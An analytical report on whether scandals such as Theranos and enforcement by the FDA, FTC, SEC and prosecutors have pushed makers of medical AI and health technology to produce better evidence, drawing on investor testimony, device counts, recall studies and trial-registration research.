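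The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and other providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports grading devices by risk but warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

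The framework for legal liability that the AMA published in October 2026 divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, rather than placing it on developers alone (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). It also singles out indemnification clauses, contract terms that a vendor can use to make a hospital cover the vendor's legal costs and damages when the vendor's software harms a patient. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that protecting patients requires each party to answer for its own part. By November, though, the headline on Bettelheim (2026) was *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*.

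Liability gives people a reason to look for faults. A company has more reason to find its product's mistakes before sale if it must pay for them than if it has passed the cost to its customers. Similarly, doctors who could not be sued for following bad advice from software might press their hospitals less hard to test it. A shield for doctors would therefore strengthen the demand for evidence only if developers took on the liability that doctors gave up.

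Makers are best equipped to do much of the work of evaluating their products, because they know how they built the model, can test it at many hospitals and can spread the cost over all their customers. But tests at other hospitals cannot show how the software will behave with one hospital's patients and settings. Michigan and Emory, for example, needed different alarm thresholds for Epic's model.

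Hospitals have asked the government for help. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the health sector wants the federal health department to support AI governance and help evaluate AI tools. Four months later, the department finalised the removal of model cards. That leaves three main sources of independent evidence about products the FDA does not review: university researchers who choose to study them, large health systems that test them for their own use, and whatever a buyer can obtain by contract.

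### Whether the demand has risen

Journals and professional bodies now ask for more than they did in 2006, and the Duke case shows that a scandal can cause such a change. They mostly ask for a fuller account of the evidence, which fits the view that scandals produce paperwork. But checklists that require error analyses and version numbers also make false claims easier to expose. Most hospitals that use predictive models say they test them, which is more than that view would suggest. It is unknown whether they test more than they did before the Michigan study.

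The American Hospital Association could help settle whether hospitals check more than before, at little expense, by keeping its survey wording the same every year and asking when each hospital first tested a model on its own patients. Researchers could then choose 100 hospitals at random from those that reported local testing and ask each for its latest test, including the sensitivity, the positive predictive value and any decision that followed. A sample of that size would estimate the share of such hospitals able to produce a test to within about ten percentage points. If most hospitals had the figures, and some had changed a threshold or switched off a tool because of them, the demand for evidence is real. If most could produce only a policy or the vendor's brochure, the survey has been measuring compliance on paper.

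## Do investors and prosecutors check claims more than before?

Investors fund a product's development before hospitals can test it. They can refuse money to a company that won't show its evidence, and so can stop overclaiming years before the product reaches a patient. Prosecutors and consumer protection agencies act later, once a company has made its claims. Theranos got past most of its investors' checks, and prosecutors then won convictions for defrauding investors.

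### Who paid for Theranos

Holmes and Balwani raised more than $800 million from investors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), which gives the government's account of the trial evidence. Much of it came from very rich individuals and families. The judge ordered the pair to repay about $125 million to the media owner Rupert Murdoch and $100 million to RDV, the DeVos family's investment firm, the two largest sums in the order (Fierce Biotech, *Theranos' Elizabeth Holmes ordered to report to prison amid appeal*). Walgreens, both a customer and an investor, was due $40 million (Fortune (2023)).

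RDV did little checking. Lisa Peterson, who handled the investment, testified that Holmes courted the DeVos family with thick binders, a long tour and an on-site blood test, Bloomberg reported. RDV had considered investing $50 million and doubled the amount after the visit. Holmes's lawyer, Lance Wade, pointed out in court that the family had hired no scientists, regulatory experts or lawyers to review the material and had not visited a Walgreens that offered the tests, according to Gulf News Blog's *Theranos FOMO kept the DeVos family from doing its investment homework* (2021).

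The binders included the report to which Holmes had added Pfizer's logo. Wade noted that Theranos's address and website appeared at the foot of every page, and Peterson said she hadn't recognised the address (The Almanac). Another investor, Daniel Mosley, called the same report the most extensive evidence he had of the technology's reliability. Pfizer's staff had found Theranos's work "not believable" and told Holmes that Pfizer had no foreseeable use for the device. A call to the right person at Pfizer would therefore probably have exposed the report.

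Checking some of the false claims didn't require a scientist. Peterson testified that RDV heard at an October 2014 meeting with Holmes that Theranos had $140 million in revenue. Audited accounts would have shown that its revenue that year was actually $150,000.

### Why specialists stayed out

None of the venture capitalists who regularly back diagnostic tests invested in Theranos, according to a critic quoted by KQED. This is partly because some declined. MedVenture Associates, which invests in medical companies, turned Holmes down early on after she could not answer technical questions. Peterson also testified that Holmes sought out wealthy families instead of larger investment firms, which might press her to take the company public.

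Bill Maris, the head of Google's venture capital arm, GV, told Business Insider that the firm could not understand how Theranos's technology worked, so it sent a member of its life-science team to take the blood test at a Walgreens. Staff there wanted more than a drop of blood. The team member refused a full draw from the arm, and a week later Theranos called him back to give more. GV did not invest.

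PFM Health Sciences, a San Francisco fund, got the same warning and invested anyway. Its managing partner, Brian Grossman, knew both finance and healthcare and had a team of experts, according to The Irish Times' *Professional investor tells of being duped by Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*. PFM sent Theranos two pages of questions about what its technology could do, and Theranos answered that it had no limitations. When Grossman went to a Walgreens, staff took blood from his arm. Balwani called this an anomaly, and he and Holmes assured Grossman that the sample had still run on a Theranos device. When Grossman asked to speak to Walgreens, Balwani discouraged it, and PFM was also denied access to the insurer UnitedHealth, Courthouse News reported. The fund invested $96.1 million in February 2014, after two months of checks, and sued in October 2016 (Fortune, 2016).

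Grossman told the court that he'd had to rely on Theranos for all his information. Even the Stanford professor he consulted had helped Holmes start the company. Demonstrations were no more reliable. In *USA v. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit describes how visitors sat in a room with a Theranos device that they believed was testing their blood. The device was running a "null protocol", and staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' machines. PFM asked better questions than RDV, but neither got an answer from anyone independent of Theranos. GV got one by being a customer, and it was willing to turn down the investment when its experience didn't match the claim.

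### What investors say they changed

Investors' accounts of what they did next differ according to how much they already knew about medicine. In McKesson Ventures' *Venture Investors* (2018), Tom Rodgers, who ran the drug distributor McKesson's investment arm, said his firm was changing nothing because the companies it backed already went through fairly robust checks. BioSpace's *Silicon Valley VCs Quietly Hiring Biotech Experts* relays a CNBC report that technology investors, including Menlo Ventures and CRV, were advertising for biotech experts, though the link to Theranos is BioSpace's own suggestion. In Entrepreneur's *What Do Pitching and Investing Look Like*, an investor recalls turning down life-science start-ups after Theranos because her firm could not vet them. Some later raised a lot of money, and she thought there was good reason for it.

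Investors are sensible to avoid companies they can't judge, but this doesn't make those companies produce evidence, since they can raise the money elsewhere. These accounts are also a few investors' descriptions of themselves. A better test is whether companies with more evidence raise more money.

### Does money follow evidence?

In 2015 John Ioannidis of Stanford, who studies the reliability of medical research, used the term "stealth research" for the way Theranos and similar companies kept their science out of peer-reviewed journals. *Metabolic profiling* (2016) summarises the argument that this leaves nobody able to tell which evidence to trust amid a mix of promising ideas, corporate announcements and media hype. Ioannidis later proposed requiring peer-reviewed articles on technologies meant to affect health care at large. In 2019 he, Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan examined healthcare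 "unicorns", private companies valued at $1 billion or more. Their paper's title reports a "lack of peer-reviewed evidence".

*Voice is the New Blood* (2025), a study of start-ups that look for signs of disease in people's voices, cites research finding that publication has no effect on a company's valuation. Publishing also takes time and money, so a start-up has little reason to do it. *Metabolic profiling* gives a counterexample. Many companies that measure large numbers of chemicals in blood sell largely to researchers, who read papers. These companies have made peer-reviewed papers part of their business strategy, because independent validation is hard for a competitor to copy or buy.

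The largest count is in *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups* (Day, Shah and colleagues, 2022), which covered 224 American companies that sold products for preventing, diagnosing or treating illness and had together raised $8.2 billion. Each company got one point for every clinical trial it had registered and one for every FDA filing. Ninety-eight companies (44%) scored zero and 45 (20%) scored five or more. Of the companies that scored zero, 32 made a numerical claim about patients' health on their websites.

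A company's score and its funding are probably weakly linked. Day and colleagues report "no correlation", which is too strong. Their r² of 0.08 corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, and by the usual test, if there were no link, one that large would appear by chance in a sample of 224 companies less than 1 time in 10,000. Part of the link may come from age, since older companies have had longer both to run trials and to raise money. Evidence still explains little of who got funded, as the score accounts for only 8% of the variation in funding.

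The score is also crude, because a trial that showed a product to be useless earns the same point as one that showed it worked. Marshall, Yurkovic and colleagues (2023), in *A Narrow Definition of Clinical Robustness*, objected that many digital health services don't need FDA approval, and wanted the score to include accreditation and other measures. Their point is fair, though they work for such a company, Included Health. Some members of Day's team work for Rock Health, a venture fund that also supplied the funding data. Day's team acknowledges that investors may be paying for what a company could become. A young company may need the money before it can afford a trial, in which case the evidence would probably come after the funding.

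Vinay, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Top-funded digital health companies offering lifestyle interventions for dementia prevention*, looked at a narrower market and read the published studies. Seven of the ten best-funded companies had no study that met the criteria:

| | Companies | Funding (€ million) | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one eligible study | 3 | 35.7 | 28% |
| No eligible study | 7 | 92.9 | 72% |

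Neurotrack had raised the most money, €50.2 million, but had no eligible study, while Beynex had raised €0.1 million and had two. The nine eligible studies had 59 participants on average, and none showed a change in dementia or a risk factor for it. Ten companies are too few to support a general rule, and the eligibility criteria excluded some kinds of research, such as proof-of-concept work.

Neither count shows whether the Theranos scandal changed how closely investors check claims. Day and colleagues studied companies that raised money between 2011 and 2020 but did not compare the years before and after 2015. Vinay and colleagues published in 2025, but their funding figures stop in January 2023, four months before Holmes went to prison. A researcher could test for a change by comparing funding rounds from before and after the scandal, using companies of the same age and recording what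 evidence each had on the day it raised the money. If investors now check more, evidence should predict funding better in the later rounds.

### What the law makes a company prove

Someone who overclaims can face four kinds of legal action in the United States, and they differ mainly in who has to prove what:

| Law | Who acts | What decides the case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fraud | Federal prosecutors | Whether the accused knowingly deceived people about something that mattered, beyond reasonable doubt | Theranos |
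| Civil securities fraud | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Whether investors got false information that mattered; carelessness is enough for some charges | Stimwave |
| Federal advertising law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Whether the claim was misleading, or the company lacked evidence when it made it | Calmara |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general | Whether the claim was deceptive; details vary by state | Pieces Technologies |

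#### Fraud

In a fraud case, the government has to prove that the company lied, and the company doesn't have to prove anything about its product. The government tends to win when the lie is concrete. Stimwave sold an implant that stimulates nerves. According to the SEC's complaint, one of the implanted parts was a piece of plastic that did nothing, and the chief executive, Laura Perryman, raised about $41 million after falsely telling investors that the FDA had approved the device (Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*). A New York jury convicted Perryman of health care fraud in 2024, and no clinical study was needed to show that plastic can't pick up a signal.

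Outcome Health, a Chicago company, put screens showing drug advertisements in doctors' waiting rooms. It charged drug companies for advertisements it did not run, and used the inflated revenue to raise money. A jury convicted two of its founders in 2023. The company lied about how many screens showed an advertisement, not about medical evidence, although the case is often listed with Theranos as a health technology fraud.

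Fraud law would be a poor tool against a sepsis alarm that misses most cases, because the alarm's maker may sincerely believe its own figures. Fraud law is also slow. Holmes entered prison nearly ten years after Theranos launched in Walgreens in September 2013.

#### The rule on health claims

The FTC requires anyone who advertises a health benefit to have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" before making the claim. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, explains that qualified people must have carried out and evaluated the research objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The company's intent doesn't matter. The rule predates the Theranos scandal, and the FTC used it in 2015 against sellers who claimed their app improved eyesight.

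In 2024 the FTC used the rule against HeHealth, whose app Calmara examined photographs for signs of more than ten sexually transmitted infections. HeHealth advertised an accuracy of over 94%. FTC staff asked for the evidence in June and found that some of the pictures used to train and test the model came from people who had never had a diagnostic test. For those pictures, the accuracy figure measured only how often the model agreed with a label that might have been wrong. The company had also tested the model on few images. The model could recognise only visible marks, so it was unreliable for people with no symptoms. The study HeHealth relied on had five authors, four of whom worked for the company or were its paid consultants.

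HeHealth agreed to withdraw the app and its claims, refund customers whose purchases it had not fulfilled and delete users' personal data, all by July 15. The matter took about a month, while federal investigators spent two and a half years on Theranos before a grand jury charged anyone. FTC staff never had to determine the app's real accuracy.

The same rule would suit an error rate like the one Pieces advertised. Pieces would have had to show a sample large enough to support a rate of 1 in 100,000, whereas its settlement with Texas required it to explain how it calculated any figure it advertised. Epic would be a harder case because it had tested its sepsis model. The argument would be about whether experts accept that test as evidence of early warning, since it included scores from after doctors had begun treatment.

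### Enforcement against AI claims in 2026

In September 2024 the FTC began a coordinated set of cases over exaggerated claims about AI, which lawyers call "AI washing". Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen cases in 2025. Many concerned claims made to businesses, so a company that sells software to hospitals can't assume that only claims made to consumers are covered. The FTC has also charged firms that supplied others with deceptive marketing material. In April 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told a Senate committee that the agency was "targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception".

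The SEC has applied existing fraud law to claims about AI. In 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, $225,000 and $175,000 respectively for advertising AI that they did not have. Neither admitted wrongdoing. The former chief executive of Kubient, which sold software for detecting fake advertisement views, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Kubient had promoted the product's results in its share offering documents without having analysed any actual data.

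Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, might go to trial for raising more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors say the true rate of automation was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders. Saniger pleaded not guilty, and the criminal court set a status conference for November 5, 2026. Quinn Emanuel says a verdict would be the first real test of these theories, because earlier AI cases ended in settlements or pleas. None of the AI cases in its survey concerned medicine.

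The FTC's proposed policy on AI accuracy, of July 7, 2026, would not raise the standard of evidence for medical AI. Hall Render's *FTC Proposes Section 5 Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) explains that it concerns companies that secretly steer a system's answers towards a goal its users would not expect. Ferguson's stated worry was "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", and the proposal suggests that federal law may override state laws that require such steering. The policy would probably cover a chatbot that quietly favoured a sponsor's drug, but not a symptom checker that missed heart attacks, as long as its maker had been honest about it, because the FTC separates steering from ordinary errors. False claims about error rates would remain deceptive under existing law. Hall Render also considers it unclear how the agency would tell improper steering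 from a legitimate safety limit, which matters for health chatbots that hold back some answers on purpose.

### Does punishment change what companies claim?

A company that weighs the risks coldly will overclaim when:

*G* > *q* × *P*

*G* is what the company gains from the claim, *q* is the chance that an authority acts, and *P* is what the company loses if it does. For most companies *q* is small. The United States had more than 1,900 digital health start-ups with over $2 million in venture funding when Day and colleagues wrote. If all of the FTC's dozen or so AI cases in 2025 had been against such companies, each would have had about a 1 in 150 chance of facing one that year. *P* would then have to be about 150 times *G* to deter a company. A $225,000 fine is far too small for a company raising millions, though losing the whole business, as Calmara's maker nearly did, might be enough.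 Blatant lies attract more attention than the average claim, so their *q* is higher.

The threat of prison gives individuals a reason not to overclaim, but that threat has become less certain. In March 2025, President Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, founder of the truck maker Nikola, whom prosecutors had charged with misleading investors. Nikola's promotional film showed a truck that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. Private lawsuits add to the risk. Investors filed 7 class actions over AI claims in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, but the rise could reflect more false claims, more AI companies or lawyers who are more eager to sue.

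Companies that do take the risk seriously may change their wording rather than their testing. Quinn Emanuel advises particular care with "concrete, verifiable metrics", and Fleischaker notes that statements about future plans may carry a different risk from claims about what a product does now. Both also tell companies to have support for what they say, but the easiest way to follow the advice is to delete the number. A hospital that reads "AI-powered insights" instead of "94% accurate" is less likely to be misled by a false figure, but it also has no accuracy claim to check.

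Punishment probably deters the crudest deceptions, such as a plastic part or a forged report, but there is little sign so far that it makes companies test their products before advertising them. The FTC's rule is the best suited of the four to change that, because companies can comply only by having the evidence first. But the FTC would need to bring far more cases about medical products than it has.

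Day and colleagues read the companies' websites in mid-2021, before the Holmes verdict and the FTC's AI cases, so their figures offer a starting point for measuring the effect. Someone could read the websites again and count how many of the 32 companies that claimed a health benefit without a trial or an FDA filing have since produced one, dropped the claim, or changed nothing. The FTC could also run an experiment. It sent HeHealth a formal notice that unsubstantiated health claims are unlawful, which exposes a company to fines if it keeps making them. If the agency sent that notice to a random half of a list of digital health companies and compared the two halves a year later, it would learn whether the threat leads companies to run studies or only to make their claims vaguer.

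## Has the evidence behind medical AI products improved?

If regulators, hospitals, investors or prosecutors have pushed makers to test their products better, the published evidence should have improved. It has improved somewhat for software that reads medical scans. Researchers in the Netherlands counted the papers behind such products in 2020 and again in 2023, and found many more the second time. But few of those papers examine whether patients did better, and the number of papers researchers find depends heavily on where they look. Buyers also need to know whether products backed by a study go wrong less often than those without one.

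### More papers in Europe

In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) listed 100 CE-marked AI products that European radiologists could buy. They searched the medical literature by product and company name, asked the companies for papers, and found no papers on 64 of the products. In a sequel with the same main title, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the search for the 173 products on a public register in March 2023.

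Both teams graded the papers on a six-level scale adapted from one that imaging researchers proposed in 1991. Level 1 covers whether the software works consistently and could be useful, and level 2 covers how accurate it is on its own. Level 3 covers whether doctors diagnose better with it, and level 4 covers whether it changes treatment. Level 5 covers whether patients live longer or better, and level 6 covers whether the benefits justify the costs.

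| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with at least one peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with a paper at level 3 or above | 18% | 31% |
| Papers found (for 2023, only those added since 2020) | 237 | 421 |
| Papers independent of the maker | 49% | 45% |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |
| Papers with data from several centres | 30% | 41% |
| Papers on patient outcomes (level 5) | 9 | 10 |

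Among the 85 products in both counts, the share with a paper rose from 39% in 2020 to 81% in 2023. Judging by the percentages, about 45 of the 88 newly listed products (51%) also had one, a larger share than in the whole market in 2020. But some of these products had been on sale for years before the register listed them.

European law requires makers to have clinical evidence but not to publish it, so the papers are some evidence that makers do more than the rules require. But the most likely reason for the growth is that the products got older. Of the products in the 2020 count with known launch dates, two thirds had been on sale for less than two and a half years, and a study takes time to run and publish. The Michigan study of Epic's sepsis alarm appeared between the two counts, but the counts can't show whether it made any difference.

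The kind of evidence changed much less than the amount. Papers at level 3 or above made up 22% of the first batch and 24% of the second. Antonissen and colleagues report that 67 of the 99 such papers in the second batch addressed level 3, where a typical study has radiologists read scans with and without the software. Only 10 concerned patient outcomes.

Fewer than half of the newer papers were independent of the maker. A maker that helps run a study can influence which patients are included, what the software is compared with, and perhaps whether the results are published. The small falls in independent and prospective papers could be due to chance, but neither measure has improved. In Ward's *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI*, Kicky van Leeuwen, the senior researcher on the 2023 count, said that the reliance on retrospective studies involving vendors limits independent evidence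 from real use.

Breast screening is the main exception. Van Leeuwen pointed to MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in mammography, as a promising step. MASAI and a large German study of AI in routine breast screening were both published too late for the 2023 count. Antonissen and colleagues think such strong evidence is still rare in the rest of radiology. A May 2026 review of software that finds and measures lung nodules supports this view. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?*, the review covered 16 products and 60 papers, of which one examined the effect on treatment and none examined patient outcomes.

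Europe's stricter device law took effect between the two counts, in May 2021. The number of new AI products for radiology fell from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. Antonissen and colleagues attribute the fall to the law and to a crowded market that had become less attractive to investors. In the United States, where the 510(k) route stayed much the same, the FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, which Almarie and colleagues call a record. The contrast suggests that the European law deterred some makers. Some may also have hurried to get certificates under the old law, which would have inflated the 2020 figure. We can't tell from these counts whether the products that never appeared would have been any good.

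### An American count with a different answer

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to a trial in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry. Twelve had results posted there, and 12 had a peer-reviewed paper. Only three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main measure was something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. In radiology, which accounts for 78% of the devices, three of 1,059 had a registered trial.

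Most of the 34 trials were modest. The main measure was accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health in 28 trials, and a process such as workflow in three. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants, and companies sponsored 32. The paper's summary describes all 34 as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective.

The European and American figures seem to conflict because the teams looked for different kinds of evidence. The European teams looked for any paper that tested a product, including papers on whether the software gave consistent measurements. Abulibdeh and colleagues mainly looked for trials listed in a public registry. They used a program to collect trial numbers from the FDA's summaries of each device, checked the trials by hand, and searched for papers that carried those numbers. They also ran an automated search for papers that named a device alongside words such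 as "mortality".

This method will miss some evidence. A summary describes what the FDA saw before authorising the device, so it can't include later trials. Makers do not have to register an accuracy test on stored scans, because American law requires registration only for device trials that are prospective, have a control group and measure health outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not open every summary and did not systematically search for unregistered studies.

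Two counts of published papers on almost the same American devices gave very different results because they looked for the papers in different places. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) searched two databases of medical papers for 691 devices authorised by July 2023 and found at least one paper for 39% of them. A review of 692 devices up to 2023, cited by Almarie and colleagues, checked whether the FDA's summaries linked to a paper on performance, and fewer than 2% did.

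| Count | Devices | Where the researchers looked | Share with a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonissen and colleagues | 173 European radiology products | Medical literature, companies' websites and the register | 66% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 American devices | Medical literature | 39% |
| Review cited by Almarie and colleagues | 692 American devices | Links in FDA summaries | Under 2% |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 American devices | Mainly trial numbers in FDA summaries | 0.9% |

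American lists also tend to count each authorisation separately, so an updated version of a product can appear as a new device with no paper of its own. This lowers the American percentages.

The higher figures are the better guide to whether anyone has published a test of a product. The lower ones are closer to showing whether the maker announced a test on patients in advance and then reported the result. The true share of devices tested on patient outcomes is probably above 0.2%, but even the much broader European search found only 19 papers on patient outcomes over eight years. If each concerned a different product on the 2023 list, they would still cover only about one product in nine.

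None of this proves that AI devices have weaker evidence than other devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't compare them with ordinary devices, most of which also reach the market without a trial. Their study also covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether the evidence is improving.

### What makers disclose

In October 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for developing medical AI, covering matters such as representative data and monitoring after sale. They were not binding. Lin and colleagues compared the FDA's public summaries for devices cleared before 2021 with those cleared from the start of 2021 to July 2023:

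| | Before 2021 (437 devices) | 2021 or later (254 devices) |
|---|---|---|
| Test data available online | 1.6% | 28% |
| Accuracy compared between groups of patients, such as men and women | 2.5% | 19% |
| Whether the study was retrospective or prospective | 39% | 52% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 37% | 13% |
| At least one peer-reviewed paper | 44% | 32% |

Makers became more open about their data and about differences between patients, but less open about safety. The fall in papers is the least worrying change, because researchers had less time to write about the newer devices. The newer devices' age can't explain the fall in safety assessments, because the FDA publishes each summary when it clears the device. The study also reports that the share of summaries mentioning clinical outcomes rose from 1% to 11%. Eleven percent would be 33 devices, but elsewhere the study counts only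 three that reported patient outcomes and five that reported gains in efficiency, so this increase is hard to rely on.

The comparison does not exactly separate devices cleared before and after the principles, because the later group includes some cleared in the ten months before the principles appeared. Openness has continued to improve in at least one respect. Almarie and colleagues found that 15.5% of summaries for devices authorised in 2024 gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, compared with 3.6% in the earlier review.

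Descriptions of the tests changed more than the tests themselves. Lin and colleagues found no significant change in the share of studies that were prospective or the share that were controlled. This fits the view that pressure for evidence mostly produces paperwork, although makers that put their test data online do more than paperwork, because outsiders can then repeat the analysis. A 2026 count of AI devices for bone and joint surgery, *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, found that 8.6% reported a formal clinical trial and 68.6% reported a test on past cases. The other 22.8% reported no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate.

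European buyers can see even less, because no public database holds the evidence behind a CE mark. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products in one of the higher European risk classes, with scores ranging from 6% to 61% of what the researchers looked for. Companies offer other kinds of reassurance instead. Murphy's *Clinical evidence is limited in many AI product promotions, analysis shows* describes a study of 1,250 documents about 393 radiology applications. The companies most often supported their claims by naming medical and academic partners (75%) or citing legal approval (72%), and gave less prominence to examples of practical benefits.

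### Does a missing study predict a recall?

If the documents that makers submit reflect a device's quality, devices with no reported clinical testing should fail more often. Researchers have tested this using recall data. In the United States, a recall can be a repair, a software fix or a warning to customers, and the product often stays on sale.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in all. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices whose summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

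Odds are the number of devices recalled divided by the number not recalled. Figures from a second study, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, show how the calculation works. They cover 903 devices, many of which were probably also in Lee and colleagues' sample:

| | Recalled | Not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| No clinical study reported, or information missing | 30 | 368 |
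| Clinical study reported | 13 | 492 |

odds ratio = (30 ÷ 368) ÷ (13 ÷ 492) = 3.1

When an event is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks. Devices without a reported study were recalled 2.9 times as often as those with one (7.5% versus 2.6%). The two studies therefore show the same raw pattern.

The pattern doesn't show that a clinical study prevents recalls, because the two groups of devices may differ in other ways (confounding). The most obvious possible difference is hardware, since some AI devices are only software and others are scanners or monitors with AI inside. In Ren and colleagues' data, 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware were recalled, against 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner can be recalled for reasons unrelated to its AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, a faulty locking mechanism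 and a battery that ran low.

It is possible to work out how much hardware would have to explain. If a clinical study made no difference, a group's recall rate would depend only on its mix of devices:

recall rate = 2.1% + 10.0% × share of devices with hardware

For hardware alone to explain the observed rates of 7.5% and 2.6%, 54% of the devices without a reported study would need to include hardware, compared with 5% of those with one. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so hardware probably doesn't account for the whole difference in rates, though it could account for much of it. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, but not for hardware.

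Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and more than 20 other characteristics, and most of the effect disappeared. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no safety reports, they estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if the maker had reported a clinical study and 4.9% if it had reported none. The margins of error overlap almost completely. They estimated that the recall rate was 1.39 times as high when information about studies was missing, but the range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no effect. They still call missing information one of the most significant factors because they counted any factor with an 80% probability of raising the risk.

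Their method may also understate the effect. It shrinks weak effects towards zero to avoid false alarms when few devices have been recalled. It also adjusts for problems that users and makers reported after sale. If poor testing leads to more of these problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment hides part of the harm from poor testing. The true effect probably lies between the two studies' estimates.

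Lee and colleagues found the largest effect for publicly traded companies, whose devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too early. Large public companies also make many of the scanners, have more units in use, and have more staff to record faults, any of which could raise their recall figures.

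Recalls are a poor measure of whether AI gives the right answer. Somebody has to notice a fault before a maker can correct it, and a program that misses one cancer in five looks the same in daily use as one that misses one in ten. Of the 40 recalled devices that Lin and colleagues list, one was recalled for low sensitivity. Most of the software faults were other problems, such as lost scans, flipped images or wrong doses. A hospital has reason to ask more questions about a product with no reported clinical study, but a reported study does not replace a test on the hospital's own patients.

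### What happened when trials had to be registered

Medical researchers must now state in a public registry, before a trial begins, what they will measure, and this rule has been in place long enough to see whether it changed results. A heart trial might record deaths, heart attacks, strokes and hospital admissions. If its researchers can choose the main outcome afterwards, they can pick whichever came out best, much as a developer can pick whichever of 20 versions of a model happened to score best.

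Scandals helped make trial registration compulsory. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued the maker of the antidepressant Paxil, accusing it of concealing trials in which the drug had not helped children. That September the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only registered trials, a rule that took effect in 2005. Weeks after the announcement, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2007 Congress made registration a legal requirement for many drug and device trials, and required researchers to post the results of many of them.

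*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. If nothing had changed, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about once in 7,000 times.

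Registration seems to have stopped researchers from choosing flattering outcomes, but the Paxil and Vioxx scandals cannot have started registration in these trials. The results changed around 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Congress had ordered that registry in 1997, partly to help patients find trials. The scandals came later and may have spread registration to other trials.

After 2000, doctors also had better drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol, so patients in the comparison groups did better and a new treatment had less room to improve on their results. Trials in other fields have produced fewer positive results as they have grown larger. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials in four leading journals. The share with no significant result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, although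 the registration rule was in force throughout. Over the same periods, the share of trials with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%, and chance has less effect on the results of larger trials. The fertility figures are weak evidence, since the earliest period had only five trials.

Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years avoids the problem of dates. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* made this comparison for acupuncture. The main result was significant in 52.7% of registered trials and 55.9% of unregistered ones. Trials registered in advance had significant results slightly more often than the rest (57.8% against 51.4%), the opposite of what one would expect if registration curbed selective reporting. With 169 trials, the study could not rule out a real difference of about 15 percentage points, and its findings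 on acupuncture may not apply to cardiology.

Counting "positive" trials is also a crude measure, because a trial can miss statistical significance if it is too small to detect a useful benefit. *Are potentially clinically meaningful benefits misinterpreted in cardiovascular randomized trials?* examined 92 heart trials without a significant result. In 25 of the 35 smaller trials and 16 of the 57 larger ones, the margin of error included a risk reduction of a quarter or more. Some treatments that Kaplan and Irvin's method would class as failures may therefore work.

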